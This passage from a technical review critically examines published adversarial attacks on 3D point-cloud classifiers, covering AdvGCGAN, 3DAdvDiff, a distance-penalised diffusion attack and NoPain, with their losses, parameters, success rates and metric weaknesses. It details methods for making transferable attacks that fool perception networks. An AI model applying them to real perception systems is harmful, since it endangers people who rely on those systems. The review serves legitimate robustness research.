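**The outlier loss, L_out,** discourages stray points. It is the average distance from each point to the farthest of its neighbours. A point far from the object has distant neighbours, so it raises the average.

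**L_UL, the uniform loss,** spreads the points evenly. It groups nearby points into clusters and multiplies two penalties for each cluster, one for having too many or too few points and one for irregular spacing. The chair results include versions with and without this term.

Dai and colleagues train the generator in two stages. They first leave out λ₁ L_obj so that the generator learns to produce ordinary objects of a requested class, then add it and continue training. A larger λ₁ raises the success rate but makes the shapes worse, and training can fail if λ₁ is too large. They consider the loss of quality acceptable when λ₁ is about 0.01.

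### Why there should be anything to find

Dai and colleagues offer a short geometric argument, which they themselves call trivial, for why such a generator can succeed. Take a classifier with only two classes and assume that its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, is nearly flat:

f(x) ≈ wᵀx + b and f_ac(x) ≈ w_acᵀx + b_ac

The target and the auxiliary classifier have different architectures and training, so their decision boundaries should differ. Dai and colleagues say that the boundaries must intersect, leaving regions where the classifiers disagree. The generator can search these regions for adversarial clouds.

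The boundaries don't have to intersect, since two parallel planes also leave a gap. But two separately trained networks very likely disagree somewhere. The argument gives weaker support for the more important claim that the auxiliary classifier is right where they disagree.

Suppose people call a seat a chair if its backrest is higher than 10 cm and a stool otherwise. The target classifier uses a threshold of 14 cm and the auxiliary classifier uses 8 cm. When the attacker requests a chair, the generator is trained to produce seats that the auxiliary classifier labels chairs and the target labels stools, which are those with backrests between 8 and 14 cm. A seat with a 12 cm backrest is a real adversarial example, because people would call it a chair. A seat with a 9 cm backrest is a stool, so the target classifier labels it correctly, but the training procedure still counts it as a successful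 attack. These false successes occupy the range from 8 to 10 cm, a third of the gap between the two classifiers, and nothing in the loss steers the generator away from them.

The auxiliary classifier is a neural network trained on the same kind of data as the target, so it can be wrong. It may be especially unreliable on the generator's output because of how AC-GANs are usually trained. *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard loss, in which the classifier learns from real examples with their true labels and from generated examples with the labels the user requested. If the generator starts to produce stools when the requested label is "chair", the classifier is trained to label them as chairs. If Dai and colleagues followed this recipe, agreement between the two networks is weak evidence of what a person would see.

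Suppose the generated examples as a whole match the real ones, and the auxiliary classifier is fixed. Gong and colleagues also proved that a generator that minimises the classification term then produces, for each class, only examples to which the auxiliary classifier gives that class the highest probability. This helps the attack if the auxiliary classifier's boundaries are close to those people would draw, but the generator will reproduce any mistakes in them.

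AdvPC provides some evidence that this kind of attack can change what an object is. Hamdi and colleagues passed their altered clouds through an autoencoder, which turns them back into natural-looking shapes. In one example, a toilet came out as a chair. The optimisation tended towards a wrong class that resembled the right one, and the untargeted version of L_obj may do the same because it pushes towards the most probable wrong label. A cloud that stays realistic while moving towards a similar class may eventually belong to that class.

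Song and colleagues dealt with this by paying people to label their images. Dai and colleagues instead rely on example pictures and numerical measures of quality, and their main paper reports no experiment in which people labelled the clouds. Their claim that the clouds can fool humans therefore has much weaker support than their claim that the clouds mislead classifiers.

### Success rates and transfer

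Dai and colleagues trained on 16 ShapeNet classes, including 3,746 chairs, but the main paper's tables of success and quality cover only chairs. The success rate was 94.34% against PointNet, 99.97% against PointNet++ and 98.58% against DGCNN. With the uniform loss, the rates were almost the same, at 93.64%, 99.97% and 99.03%. The PointNet++ result is weak evidence for the effect of L_obj, because that network mislabelled nearly all of the generated clouds even before the second stage of training.

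For comparison, the paper lists the success rates of three bounded attacks on PointNet. The point-shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues reached 100%, LG-GAN 77.57%, and IFGM, which repeatedly moves points in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, 66.14%. The paper gives these figures "for reference only" because the other attacks start from clean clouds. This caution is justified, since bounded attacks are scored on real chairs, some of which may be hard to attack, while AdvGCGAN is scored on its own generator's output, which can leave out difficult chairs.

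Dai and colleagues are less cautious in the abstract, where they claim a higher success rate than existing attacks, even though the attack by Xiang and colleagues did better on PointNet. Dai and colleagues also say that AdvGCGAN did significantly better than LG-GAN on PointNet++ and DGCNN, but the table has LG-GAN results only for PointNet.

Transfer was very uneven. Clouds made for PointNet misled DGCNN in 60.49% of cases, or 74.74% with the uniform loss. LG-GAN's clouds for PointNet misled DGCNN in 27.62% of cases in the same comparison. AdvGCGAN's clouds for DGCNN misled PointNet in only 2.13% of cases, or 3.68% with the uniform loss. Transfer to PointNet++ was above 96% in every version of AdvGCGAN, but PointNet++ mislabels this generator's clouds anyway.

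Dai and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the features each network uses. PointNet++ and DGCNN use local detail as well as overall shape, so a change in overall shape that misleads PointNet can mislead them too, but a change in local detail that misleads DGCNN may not affect PointNet.

This is plausible, but it can't be a general rule about the two networks. Hamdi and colleagues found that adversarial clouds transferred best when they were made on DGCNN. At a perturbation limit of 0.18, AdvPC transferred about equally well in both directions, with 19.6% from DGCNN to PointNet and 22.4% from PointNet to DGCNN. At 0.45, DGCNN was the better source, with 32.8% compared with 20.4%. Which direction works better seems to depend on the attack as well as the networks.

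If the low transfer rate from DGCNN to PointNet counts any wrong label, PointNet gave the requested label to almost 98% of the clouds AdvGCGAN made for DGCNN. PointNet was not used to train that generator, so its labels are better evidence than the auxiliary classifier's that these clouds still have the right overall shape. The clouds made for PointNet lack this support because all three networks mislabel most of them. They may be chairs with an unusually general adversarial effect, or they may be poor chairs.

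### Measuring quality and variety

Dai and colleagues have no original cloud to compare against, so they assess their generator with three measures from *Learning Representations and Generative Models for 3D Point Clouds* (Achlioptas, Diamanti and colleagues, 2017). Each measure compares a set of generated clouds with a set of real ones.

Coverage (COV) is the share of real clouds that are matched at least once when each generated cloud is matched to its most similar real cloud. Higher is better.

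Minimum matching distance (MMD) is the distance from each real cloud to the most similar generated cloud, averaged over all real clouds, so lower is better.

Both need a distance between two clouds, either the Chamfer distance (CD), here squared and summed in both directions, or the earth mover's distance (EMD). EMD is the smallest total distance over all ways of pairing each point of one cloud with exactly one point of the other. It therefore increases if a generator puts too many points in one part of the object, while CD may not.

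Four real chairs, represented as points on a line at 0, 10, 20 and 30, can illustrate how COV and MMD behave. If a generator produces chairs at 9, 10, 11 and 12, all four are closest to the real chair at 10, so COV is 25%. The distances from the real chairs to the nearest generated ones are 9, 0, 8 and 18, so MMD, their average, is 8.75. A generator that produces chairs at 1, 11, 21 and 31 has a COV of 100% and an MMD of 1. If it also produces a useless shape at 500, neither score changes.

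Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) ignores individual objects. Achlioptas and colleagues divide space into 28 × 28 × 28 cells and count what share of all points in each set falls into each cell. With P and Q for the two resulting distributions and M for their average,

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. JSD is zero if the two sets fill space in the same proportions, and it rises as they diverge.

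Dai and colleagues report that the second stage of training does not notably reduce quality if the parameters are set properly. Their chair results without the uniform loss, with COV and JSD multiplied by 100, are as follows:

| Generator | MMD-CD (lower is better) | MMD-EMD (lower is better) | COV-CD (higher is better) | COV-EMD (higher is better) | JSD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
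| Before attack training | 0.0023 | 0.09 | 15 | 7 | 17 |
| Target PointNet | 0.0029 | 0.16 | 3 | 6 | 41 |
| Target PointNet++ | 0.0029 | 0.16 | 3 | 12 | 41 |
| Target DGCNN | 0.0018 | 0.16 | 15 | 2 | 29 |

With PointNet as the target, all five measures get worse. COV-CD falls from 15 to 3, and JSD rises from 17 to 41. Adding the uniform loss leaves COV-CD at 3 and lowers JSD only to 36. The claim fits DGCNN better, where COV-CD stays at 15 and MMD-CD improves, but the two EMD measures and JSD still get worse.

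The PointNet++ row is puzzling. Dai and colleagues suggest that its success rate was achieved without attack training. If so, its quality scores should match those in the first row, but they are nearly identical to PointNet's.

The difference between PointNet and DGCNN fits the explanation for the uneven transfer. To mislead a network that relies on the overall shape, the generator may have to change that shape, which moves many points and raises JSD. To mislead DGCNN, it may only have to change local detail. If so, the clouds that transfer best also look least like real chairs, and some of the 60.49% may come from poor shapes. Dai and colleagues explain the better scores with DGCNN differently, saying that a more accurate target leads to more natural clouds.

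Even the first row's coverage is low compared with other work. Shu and colleagues reported a COV-CD of 58 and a JSD of 11.9 for chairs from tree-GAN, on which AdvGCGAN's generator is based. In *PointFlow* (2019), which introduced another generator, real chairs from the training set had a COV-CD of 57.25 and a JSD of 1.50 when compared with a separate set of real chairs. Coverage stays below 100 even for real chairs because several of them can have the same nearest neighbour. The comparison between papers is rough, since they may have prepared and sampled their clouds differently, but a drop from 58 to 15 is large.

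The auxiliary classifier may be partly responsible. Gong and colleagues trained an AC-GAN on two groups of handwritten digits, one with equal numbers of 0s and 1s and the other with equal numbers of 0s and 2s, so a 0 gave no clue to its group. The GAN generated fewer 0s as the weight on the auxiliary classifier increased. Similarly, a furniture generator could leave out chairs that resemble sofas or stools and produce only those the classifier recognises easily. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (2021) proves that the problem remains when the classifier learns from both real and generated examples, because the classifier still cannot tell the two apart.

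Attack training can reduce variety further. L_obj rewards the generator for clouds that mislead PointNet, and no term in the loss rewards variety. If the generator finds a few kinds of chair that PointNet misclassifies, it can lower the loss by mapping most random vectors to those kinds. Song and colleagues kept their search close to its random starting point partly to prevent this.

A COV-CD of 3 means that only 3 out of 100 real chairs are the closest match for any generated cloud. The most obvious explanation is that the generator produces only a few kinds of chair. Alternatively, if all the generated chairs had the same distortion, such as being too small or off-centre, they could be closest to the same few real chairs while still differing from one another. LG-GAN's clouds were off-centre, and centring them reduced their success. Centring and rescaling AdvGCGAN's clouds before recomputing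 COV-CD would help distinguish the two explanations.

The three measures also have weaknesses, described in *PointFlow*. A generator can reach perfect coverage with clouds that are far from every real one. MMD barely changes when bad clouds are added, as long as there are some good ones, as with the useless shape at 500. A generator that always outputs the same average shape can get a perfect JSD. On all three measures, some generated shapes scored better than real ones.

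*PointFlow* therefore uses another test, 1-nearest-neighbour accuracy. The test mixes real and generated clouds, then classifies each cloud as real or generated according to which kind its nearest neighbour is. Accuracy near 50% means the two sets are hard to tell apart, and accuracy near 100% means they are clearly different. *Rethinking Metrics and Diffusion Architecture for 3D Point Cloud Generation* (2025) also treats this test as better suited to point clouds than the older measures. Dai and colleagues do not report this accuracy.

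If the low coverage does reflect a lack of variety, the success rate of 94.34% applies to a narrow range of chairs. Ten thousand generated clouds might be small variations on a few designs, and PointNet's errors on them would be weak evidence of how it handles other chairs. This would be a problem for someone using AdvGCGAN to test a classifier, because the test would omit most kinds of chair, but not for an attacker who needs only one misclassified chair.

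## 3DAdvDiff: completing a fragment of a real object with a diffusion model

AdvGCGAN generates a point cloud from only noise and a class label. 3DAdvDiff, the attack by Dai and Xiao, starts with 200 points from the surface of a real object, such as the visible side of a chair, and uses a diffusion model to fill in the rest. In the last steps, the attack shifts the new points towards a shape that a classifier mislabels. 3DAdvDiff is an unbounded attack, but it does not generate the object from scratch, since about a tenth of the 2,048 points in the finished cloud come from the real object.

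### Adding noise and removing it

Dai and Xiao used an existing diffusion model, Point-Voxel Diffusion (PVD), which Zhou, Du and Wu (2021) introduced in *3D Shape Generation and Completion through Point-Voxel Diffusion*. Its forward process turns a real cloud x₀ into noise over 1,000 steps. Each step shrinks the coordinates slightly and adds Gaussian noise ε, which consists of random numbers from a bell curve:

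xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

The number βₜ sets how much noise step t adds. For chairs and cars, it rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.01. Because Gaussian noise adds up in a simple way, one formula gives the result of the first t steps:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here αₜ = 1 − βₜ, and ᾱₜ is the product of the α's up to step t. With the chair settings, a cloud after 200 steps consists of the original coordinates times 0.90, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.44. After 1,000 steps, the factor is 0.08 and almost nothing of the chair remains.

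The network, ε_θ, learns to estimate the noise. Training picks a real cloud, a step t and some noise ε, computes xₜ with the formula above, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

To generate a shape, PVD starts from pure noise and runs the reverse process, from t = 1,000 down to 1:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · ( xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ) + √βₜ · z

The large bracket removes a small part of the estimated noise, and the factor 1/√αₜ reverses the shrinking. The last term adds a little fresh noise z.

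PVD's network combines individual points with a voxel grid. Zhou, Du and Wu found that a diffusion model based on PointNet++ alone produced no visible shapes, while one based only on voxels produced noisy shapes. In the nearest-neighbour test from *PointFlow*, where 50% is ideal, PVD's chairs scored 56.3% with the Chamfer distance and 53.3% with the earth mover's distance. There is therefore better evidence for the quality of the generator Dai and Xiao started with than for the quality of AdvGCGAN's.

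PVD completes a fragment by keeping its points fixed and applying noise only to the others. Zhou, Du and Wu give the network 200 points from the fragment and 1,848 points of noise. After each reverse step, they reset the 200 points to their original positions. The other 1,848 gradually form a shape that fits the fragment.

The fragments come from simulated depth scans that each show a ShapeNet object from one side. How much the completions vary depends on the view. Given a chair seen from below, PVD produced six chairs that matched the scan but looked clearly different from other angles. Given a scan of a real chair from the front, it produced nearly the same completion each time. PVD also completed part of a sedan as a van, so a completion can differ a lot from the original object and still belong to the same class.

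### Steering the completion towards an error

3DAdvDiff leaves the network's weights unchanged and alters only the reverse process. In the last 200 of the 1,000 steps, it adds a second movement to the free points:

x̃ₜ₋₁ = (ordinary reverse step) + a · βₜ · ∇L(f(xₜ), y)

The tilde marks the free points, f is the surrogate classifier, and y is the object's true label. The loss L is high when f gives the true label a low probability. Moving the points along the gradient ∇L raises the loss fastest, and a, which Dai and Xiao set to 0.4, controls the strength of the push. Their published formula has a minus sign before this term, which would make the classifier more confident in the true label. The version above has a plus sign because they describe the attack as untargeted.

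Dai and Xiao apply no guidance during the first 800 steps because the points are still too disorganised for it to be useful. The guidance is strongest when it begins because βₜ shrinks towards the end of the process. With the chair settings, about half of the total weight falls between steps 200 and 140. The diffusion model then has another 140 steps to fit the displaced points into a plausible shape. A bounded attack that shifts the points of a finished cloud has no later steps to correct the shape, which may be why Dai and Xiao's examples look smoother.

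The fragment and the diffusion model both help to preserve the true label. Dai and Xiao used public PVD models for aeroplanes, chairs and cars, and a model trained only on chairs will tend to complete a fragment as a chair. AdvGCGAN instead relies on an auxiliary classifier to preserve the label, and that classifier can misclassify the same shapes as the target. The guidance in 3DAdvDiff can still push a shape out of its class, and Dai and Xiao report no experiment in which people labelled the finished clouds.

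### Three additions

The basic version of 3DAdvDiff uses PointNet as its only surrogate. A stronger version, 3DAdvDiff-ens, adds three changes, two to improve transfer and one to improve the shapes.

To make the guidance depend less on individual points, the attack computes the gradient on several random subsamples of the cloud. Each subsample keeps all 200 fragment points and each free point with a probability of one half, which leaves about 1,124 points on average. The attack then averages the gradients over M = 5 subsamples:

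∇L = (1/M) · sum over s of ∇L(f(xₛ), y)

Suppose PointNet's label for a chair depends mainly on one critical point at the tip of a leg. With the full cloud, the gradient would concentrate on this point, and moving it might have no effect on a different classifier. The point is missing from about half of the subsamples, where the label depends on other parts of the chair, so the averaged gradient also covers those parts. Other classifiers are more likely to rely on some of them than on the one point. Dai and Xiao describe this as accounting for model uncertainty, an idea they took from earlier work in which less certain surrogates produced more transferable attacks.

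The second change combines three surrogates: PointNet, DGCNN and PRC, a network from a 2022 study of corrupted point clouds. The attack adds up their weighted outputs for each class and computes a single loss from the sum:

L = −log softmax( sum over n of wₙ · pₙ(y | xₜ) )

Here pₙ is the output of surrogate n and wₙ is its weight. Softmax converts the class sums into probabilities. The weights depend on the share of clouds each surrogate classifies correctly, presumably to concentrate on the surrogates the attack has not yet misled. Dai and Xiao found that gradients from different architectures point in very different directions. A change that misleads three different networks is less likely to exploit a quirk of one of them, so it is more likely to mislead a fourth.

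The third change limits the damage to the shape. At each guided step, the attack moves only the 200 free points with the highest saliency scores. A point's score is the sum of the loss's derivatives with respect to its x, y and z coordinates. Positive and negative derivatives can cancel, so a point with derivatives of 3, −3 and 0 scores zero even though moving it would affect the loss. The selected points can change from step to step, so the guidance may move far more than 200 points in total.

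### Results on ShapeNet

Dai and Xiao tested the attack on eight classifiers, including several newer ones than those in the AdvGCGAN experiments. The strongest bounded attack in their comparison is PF-Attack, which its creators designed for transfer. It uses PointNet as its surrogate and may change each coordinate by up to 0.16. These are the success rates over all the tested classes, apparently aeroplanes, chairs and cars:

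| Target classifier | PF-Attack | 3DAdvDiff, one surrogate | 3DAdvDiff-ens, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 24.2% | 73.2% | 97.0% |
| DGCNN | 6.7% | 12.6% | 99.9% (surrogate) |
| PointConv | 5.1% | 55.3% | 94.5% |
| CurveNet | 3.8% | 40.5% | 93.5% |
| PCT | 1.2% | 32.6% | 80.5% |
| PRC | 2.4% | 25.9% | 99.9% (surrogate) |
| GDANet | 1.9% | 16.0% | 85.2% |
| Reported black-box average | 6.2% | 36.6% | 90.1% |

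The seven rates for PF-Attack average 6.5%, slightly more than the paper's figure. The 36.6% average covers all seven classifiers in the table, while the 90.1% average leaves out DGCNN and PRC because they served as surrogates. On the five remaining classifiers, the version with one surrogate averages 43.5%, so the stronger version roughly doubles the success rate.

It would be easy to credit this improvement to the two extra surrogates, but experiments on chairs suggest that subsampling contributes more. The last column below uses the same five classifiers throughout:

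| Version, tested on chairs | Reported average | Average over the same five classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 3DAdvDiff alone | 19.0% | 21.9% |
| With subsampling | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| With three surrogates | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| With all three additions | 85.2% | 85.2% |

With subsampling, an attacker whose only surrogate is PointNet achieves most of the full result. This is useful because a second or third surrogate takes work to obtain and train, while subsampling needs only computing time. The main exception is PRC, where subsampling alone reached 59.5%.

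Dai and Xiao also applied the additions to three bounded attacks. Over the whole ShapeNet test set, AdvPC's average rose from 7.0% to 33.8%, and the averages of the other two rose from about 10% to about 25%. The additions therefore help attacks that use no diffusion model, but leave them far below 90%. The two experiments cover different classes, so the remaining gap is only a rough measure of what the diffusion model contributes.

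The choice of classes probably makes the gap look larger. ShapeNet's five largest classes contain half of the objects but supplied only 14% of the successes in a test of a standard bounded attack. Classifiers are trained on many chairs, aeroplanes and cars and are hard to fool on them. 3DAdvDiff can attack only these large classes, because the others have too little data to train a good diffusion model. In *Supplementary Materials for Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models*, Dai and Xiao repeated the comparison on ModelNet40, with PVD trained on its eight largest classes. The attacks ranked in the same order, but the bounded one, PF-Attack, was much closer to 3DAdvDiff. It averaged 40.7%, compared with 68.2% for 3DAdvDiff with one surrogate and 97.2% with three.

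PF-Attack may no longer be the best bounded attack to compare with either. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) describes a newer attack that also starts from PointNet. It transfers to recent classifiers significantly better than PF-Attack and the other older attacks in the paper's comparison, and it takes less time than PF-Attack.

3DAdvDiff-ens takes 60.8 seconds per example, compared with 38.6 for PF-Attack and 1.1 for PGD, a simple bounded attack that follows the gradient. The 1,000 reverse steps probably take up most of that time. A faster sampling method with 200 steps cut the time to 13.5 seconds and lowered the success rate only from 90.1% to 89.9%. A minute per example is no obstacle for an attacker who prepares a few objects in advance, but it would be more of a problem for a defender who wants to generate thousands of examples for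 training.

### Twenty attempts per fragment

Dai and Xiao generate 20 "views" for each fragment and save only those that mislead the surrogates. The supplement describes these as 20 different point clouds for one fragment, among which the attacker can look for the most vulnerable. But in the PVD paper, the 20 views are partial scans of one object from different directions. The attack may therefore get its 20 attempts by completing 20 fragments of the same object instead of one fragment 20 times.

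This can turn a modest chance of success into near certainty. If each attempt had a 20% chance of misleading the surrogates, independently of the others, all 20 would fail with a probability of

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

About 99% of fragments would then yield at least one success. With a 5% chance per attempt, 64% still would. But attempts on the same object are probably not independent, because some objects are harder than others. If half the fragments had a 40% chance per attempt and the other half had none, the average chance would again be 20%, but only half of the fragments would yield a success.

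The actual chance per attempt may be well above 20%. Dai and Xiao also tested a from-scratch version, in which PVD generates a whole chair from noise, without a fragment or the 20 views. It misled PointNet, its surrogate, in 90.1% of cases, compared with 99.9% for completion. Its average black-box success rate was 26.8%, compared with 19.0% for completion. Repeated attempts are therefore not necessary for a high success rate, at least against the surrogate. The fragment seems to help more with quality, since the shapes generated without one were somewhat worse.

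If the success rates are calculated only from saved clouds, the rate against the surrogates is close to 100% by construction. The black-box rates are then measured on clouds that have already misled one or three networks, and such clouds are more likely to mislead another. Objects that are easy to attack may also count more often than hard ones. If one chair yields 18 saved clouds and another yields two, the first accounts for 90% of the pair's test clouds.

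An attacker can reasonably discard the failures, because they own the surrogates and can check each cloud before using it. The black-box rate therefore measures how likely a checked cloud is to work on the real target, but it overestimates how often a classifier errs on plausible chairs.

Some of the errors may also come from rotation. Dai and Xiao say that the views help them find a vulnerable rotation, because 3D classifiers are sensitive to rotation. A chair lying on its side is still a chair, so misclassifying it counts as a success under the unbounded definition, but an attacker could rotate a real chair without a diffusion model. The guidance clearly matters for transfer, since subsampling changes only the gradient and raises the average from 19.0% to 75.5%. However, the paper's tables include no test of unguided completions with the same views, which would show how many errors the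 guidance adds.

### What the limit of 0.16 covers

In slides on the paper, Dai and Xiao call outputs like 3DAdvDiff's "unrestricted", and the way the attack works supports this. The attack can look bounded because they state their goal in the usual bounded form, as finding a misclassified cloud at the smallest distance from the original. They also clip the guidance at an L-infinity norm of 0.16, the same limit they give the bounded attacks.

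The clipping limits how far the guidance may push the points during the reverse process, but not how far the finished cloud may be from the real object. Suppose the fragment is the underside of a seat from a chair with a tall back and armrests. The random noise may lead PVD towards a chair with a low back and no armrests, and the guidance then shifts some of its points by up to 0.16. The result stays close to the low-backed chair that PVD would have made without the guidance, but it may be far from the original chair.

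The paper's distance measurements have the same limitation. Dai and Xiao note that a diffusion model can produce a completely different shape, which makes a fair comparison with bounded attacks difficult. They therefore generate each cloud with and without guidance, using the same random numbers, and measure the distance between the two. The Chamfer distance is 0.0014 for 3DAdvDiff, compared with 0.0046 for PGD and 0.0025 for PF-Attack. The lower value doesn't show that 3DAdvDiff stays closer to real data, because its distance is measured from another generated cloud, while those of the bounded attacks are measured from real objects. PVD completions of chairs without any attack had an average Chamfer distance of 0.0032 from the true object, although the two papers may scale their clouds differently.

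Low distances are also weak evidence that a person would accept the shape. Dai and Xiao acknowledge in a figure caption that their black-box examples look less natural than the white-box ones. As with AdvGCGAN, the high transfer rates may therefore be partly due to poorer shapes. Without human labels, one cannot tell how many of the saved clouds still show a recognisable chair, car or aeroplane.

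### Diffusion with a distance penalty

An attack that uses a diffusion model is not necessarily unbounded. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model*, start from a complete clean cloud and penalise distance from it. Their diffusion model also takes a latent code that specifies the kind of shape to restore. To attack a chair, they encode an object from another class, such as a table, and run the reverse process on the chair with the table's code. Each step moves the points slightly towards a table shape, while the penalty pulls them back towards the original chair.

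The penalty uses a density-aware version of the Chamfer distance. Each point contributes

1 − (1/n) · e^(−α·d)

where d is the distance to the nearest point in the other cloud, n is the number of points that share this neighbour, and α is a constant. A point with a perfect match of its own contributes zero. If four points crowd around the same neighbour, each contributes at least 0.75, even at zero distance. The measure averages these values in both directions, so it discourages clumps as well as large movements. A second penalty, the mean squared displacement, removes outliers at the end. In a test on chairs, adding it reduced the Hausdorff distance by about two thirds and the success rate only from 73% to 71%.

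Zhao and colleagues call the attack black-box. They mention using queries to improve it, but their published loss contains only the two distance terms and no classifier output. If the loss is complete, the attack needs no surrogate and would count as no-box.

On ModelNet40, 3DAdvDiff had a success rate of 86% against PointNet++ and PointConv and 87% against CurveNet. I-FGSM, a bounded attack that repeatedly moves points along the gradient, reached 76% to 78% against the same classifiers, with PointNet as the surrogate and changes of up to 0.32 allowed in each coordinate. The advantage of 3DAdvDiff is thus about ten percentage points, far less than the gap Dai and Xiao report. The I-FGSM limit here is twice the one Dai and Xiao used, which probably explains part of the difference.

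The attack's success rate against PointConv on ModelNet40 without a defence is 86% in one of the paper's comparisons and 94.5% in another, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference. On ShapeNet, success ranged from 64% for chairs to 93% for benches, both against CurveNet. Benches are a smaller class than chairs, so this may be another case where classifiers are weaker on classes with less training data.

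Judging by Zhao and colleagues' own measurements, their changes would be easy to see, although they describe them as imperceptible. The average Chamfer distance on ModelNet40 is 0.017 and the average Hausdorff distance is 0.074. Both are squared, according to their formulas. The square roots give a typical distance of about 0.13 from the nearest original point, and about 0.27 for the farthest point, when the object fits in a cube with sides of length 1. The changes could also affect the true label, because the latent code pulls the object towards a different class, and here too nobody checked the labels by hand. In their conclusion, Zhao and colleagues also claim that the attack misled an autopilot under varied lighting, but the experiments they report use only digital objects from ModelNet40 and ShapeNet.

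The more recent *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) applies guided diffusion to LiDAR range images, in which each pixel records the distance to a surface. It presents its method as a continuation of unrestricted attacks on ordinary images, which first used GANs and later moved to diffusion models because these produce better images. For range images, the generator has to produce a plausible scan from one viewpoint, not just a plausible object.

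## NoPain: mixing classes without access to any classifier

*NoPain* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) produces attack clouds without using a target or surrogate classifier, whereas AdvGCGAN trains its generator on the target's scores and 3DAdvDiff follows a surrogate's gradients. NoPain encodes real objects as latent codes, mixes the codes of two dissimilar objects and decodes the mixture. A shape between a stool and a lamp resembles little in a classifier's training data, so any classifier trained on the same kind of data may misclassify it, even if the attacker doesn't know the classifier's architecture or parameters.

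Li and colleagues chose this approach because attacks optimised against a surrogate network tend to exploit that network's peculiarities and transfer poorly to others. The earlier no-box attacks they list targeted images and human skeletons (the joint positions from which software recognises actions). NoPain requires a collection of objects and an autoencoder trained on similar ones. It makes every attack cloud from the encodings of two real objects, so it is not a from-scratch attack.

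### The samples AE-OT throws away

Most of NoPain's method comes from an image generator that An, Guo and colleagues (2020) introduced in *AE-OT*. The generator maps random noise to a latent code and decodes the code into an image. Real images form separate clusters in latent space, such as one for each digit. An ordinary neural network is continuous, so it cannot jump between clusters and sends some of the noise into the gaps. An and colleagues mention generated digits that mix a 0 and an 8 and are neither.

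AE-OT avoids such mixtures by calculating where the gaps are and discarding any noise that would land in one. NoPain does nearly the same calculation but keeps the mixtures.

### Optimal transport from noise to codes

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Suppose a city has to assign its residents to schools with equal numbers of places and wants to minimize the total squared distance between homes and schools. The best solution divides the city into catchment areas, one for each school. In NoPain, the residents are random noise vectors and the schools are the latent codes of N objects. Each code should receive 1/N of the noise.

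If the codes had no fixed shares, each noise vector x would simply go to the nearest code. The code yᵢ that minimises ½‖x − yᵢ‖² is also the one that maximises ⟨yᵢ, x⟩ − ½‖yᵢ‖², where ⟨yᵢ, x⟩ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. To give every code an equal share, one replaces the second term with an adjustable number hᵢ:

πᵢ(x) = ⟨yᵢ, x⟩ + hᵢ

The graph of πᵢ is a plane, or a hyperplane when x has more than two entries, and hᵢ raises or lowers it. The transport map sends each noise vector to the code whose plane is highest at that point. The noise vectors sent to code i form its cell. Solving the transport problem therefore means finding the height vector h = (h₁, …, h_N).

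If the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 3 and the three codes are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the planes are the lines x + h₁, 2x + h₂ and 6x + h₃. With all heights at zero, the third line is the highest everywhere, so code 6 gets all the noise. Lowering that line relative to the others gives them a share. With heights of 0, −1 and −9, code 1 gets the noise between 0 and 1, code 2 gets the noise between 1 and 2, and code 6 gets the rest.

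Li and colleagues find the heights by repeated sampling. They start with all heights at zero, draw ten noise vectors per object and measure the share wᵢ that falls into each cell. They then lower the planes whose cells receive too many vectors, raise those whose cells receive too few, and repeat. After 50 rounds without progress, they double the number of samples. They stop when the sum of the squared errors (wᵢ − 1/N)² is below 0.002.

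This limit is loose for a large collection. ModelNet40 has 2,468 test objects, and a map that divided all the noise equally among only 416 of them would meet the limit. The computed heights may be much better than that, but the stopping rule does not ensure that every object gets a cell of the right size, or any cell.

### Finding the large jumps

In the example, the output jumps from 1 to 2 where the noise passes 1, and from 2 to 6 where it passes 2. A map like this is constant within each cell and jumps at every border. Most of these jumps lead from one object to a very similar one, which doesn't help an attacker, so the attacker has to find the large ones.

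The highest parts of all the planes form a surface like a roof, with a crease above each border. Li and colleagues call these borders singular boundaries. The slope changes at each crease by exactly the difference between the two codes. *Convex Smoothed Autoencoder-Optimal Transport model* (Mustafi, 2021) describes the places that produce mixtures as sharp ridges, where two planes meet at a large angle.

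For each object, they draw a noise vector from its cell and look at the 11 planes that come next in height at that point. They compare the object's code yᵢ with each neighbouring code yₖ:

θ = ⟨yᵢ, yₖ⟩ / ( ‖yᵢ‖ · ‖yₖ‖ )

A border counts as singular if θ is greater than a threshold τ, which is 1.6 for ModelNet40 and 0.9 for ShapeNet Part, a subset of ShapeNet with 16 categories. However, the formula for θ, as printed, gives the cosine of the angle between the two codes. A cosine is never greater than 1, so no pair of ModelNet40 objects could pass.

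Li and colleagues probably left out an inverse cosine, which would turn θ into an angle in radians and make the thresholds about 92 and 52 degrees. The error may come from An and colleagues, who print the same formula and also call the result an angle. The experiments support this reading too, since Li and colleagues report that a higher τ makes the attack clouds differ more from the originals. A higher minimum angle would have this effect because it selects less similar codes, while a higher minimum cosine would select more similar ones. Li and colleagues could instead have used one minus the cosine, which ranges from 0 to 2. A threshold of 1.6 would then mean an angle of at least 127 degrees.

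Even the angle between two codes is an imperfect measure of the jump, because it doesn't depend on their lengths. Codes 2 and 6 in the example point in the same direction, so the angle between them is zero, although the jump is the largest on the map. The test also doesn't use class labels. An and colleagues note that singularities can occur within a single cluster if it has an irregular shape, and give the example of a generated face with mismatched eyes. NoPain might similarly find a singular boundary between an office chair and a rocking chair, and mixing them might just produce another chair.

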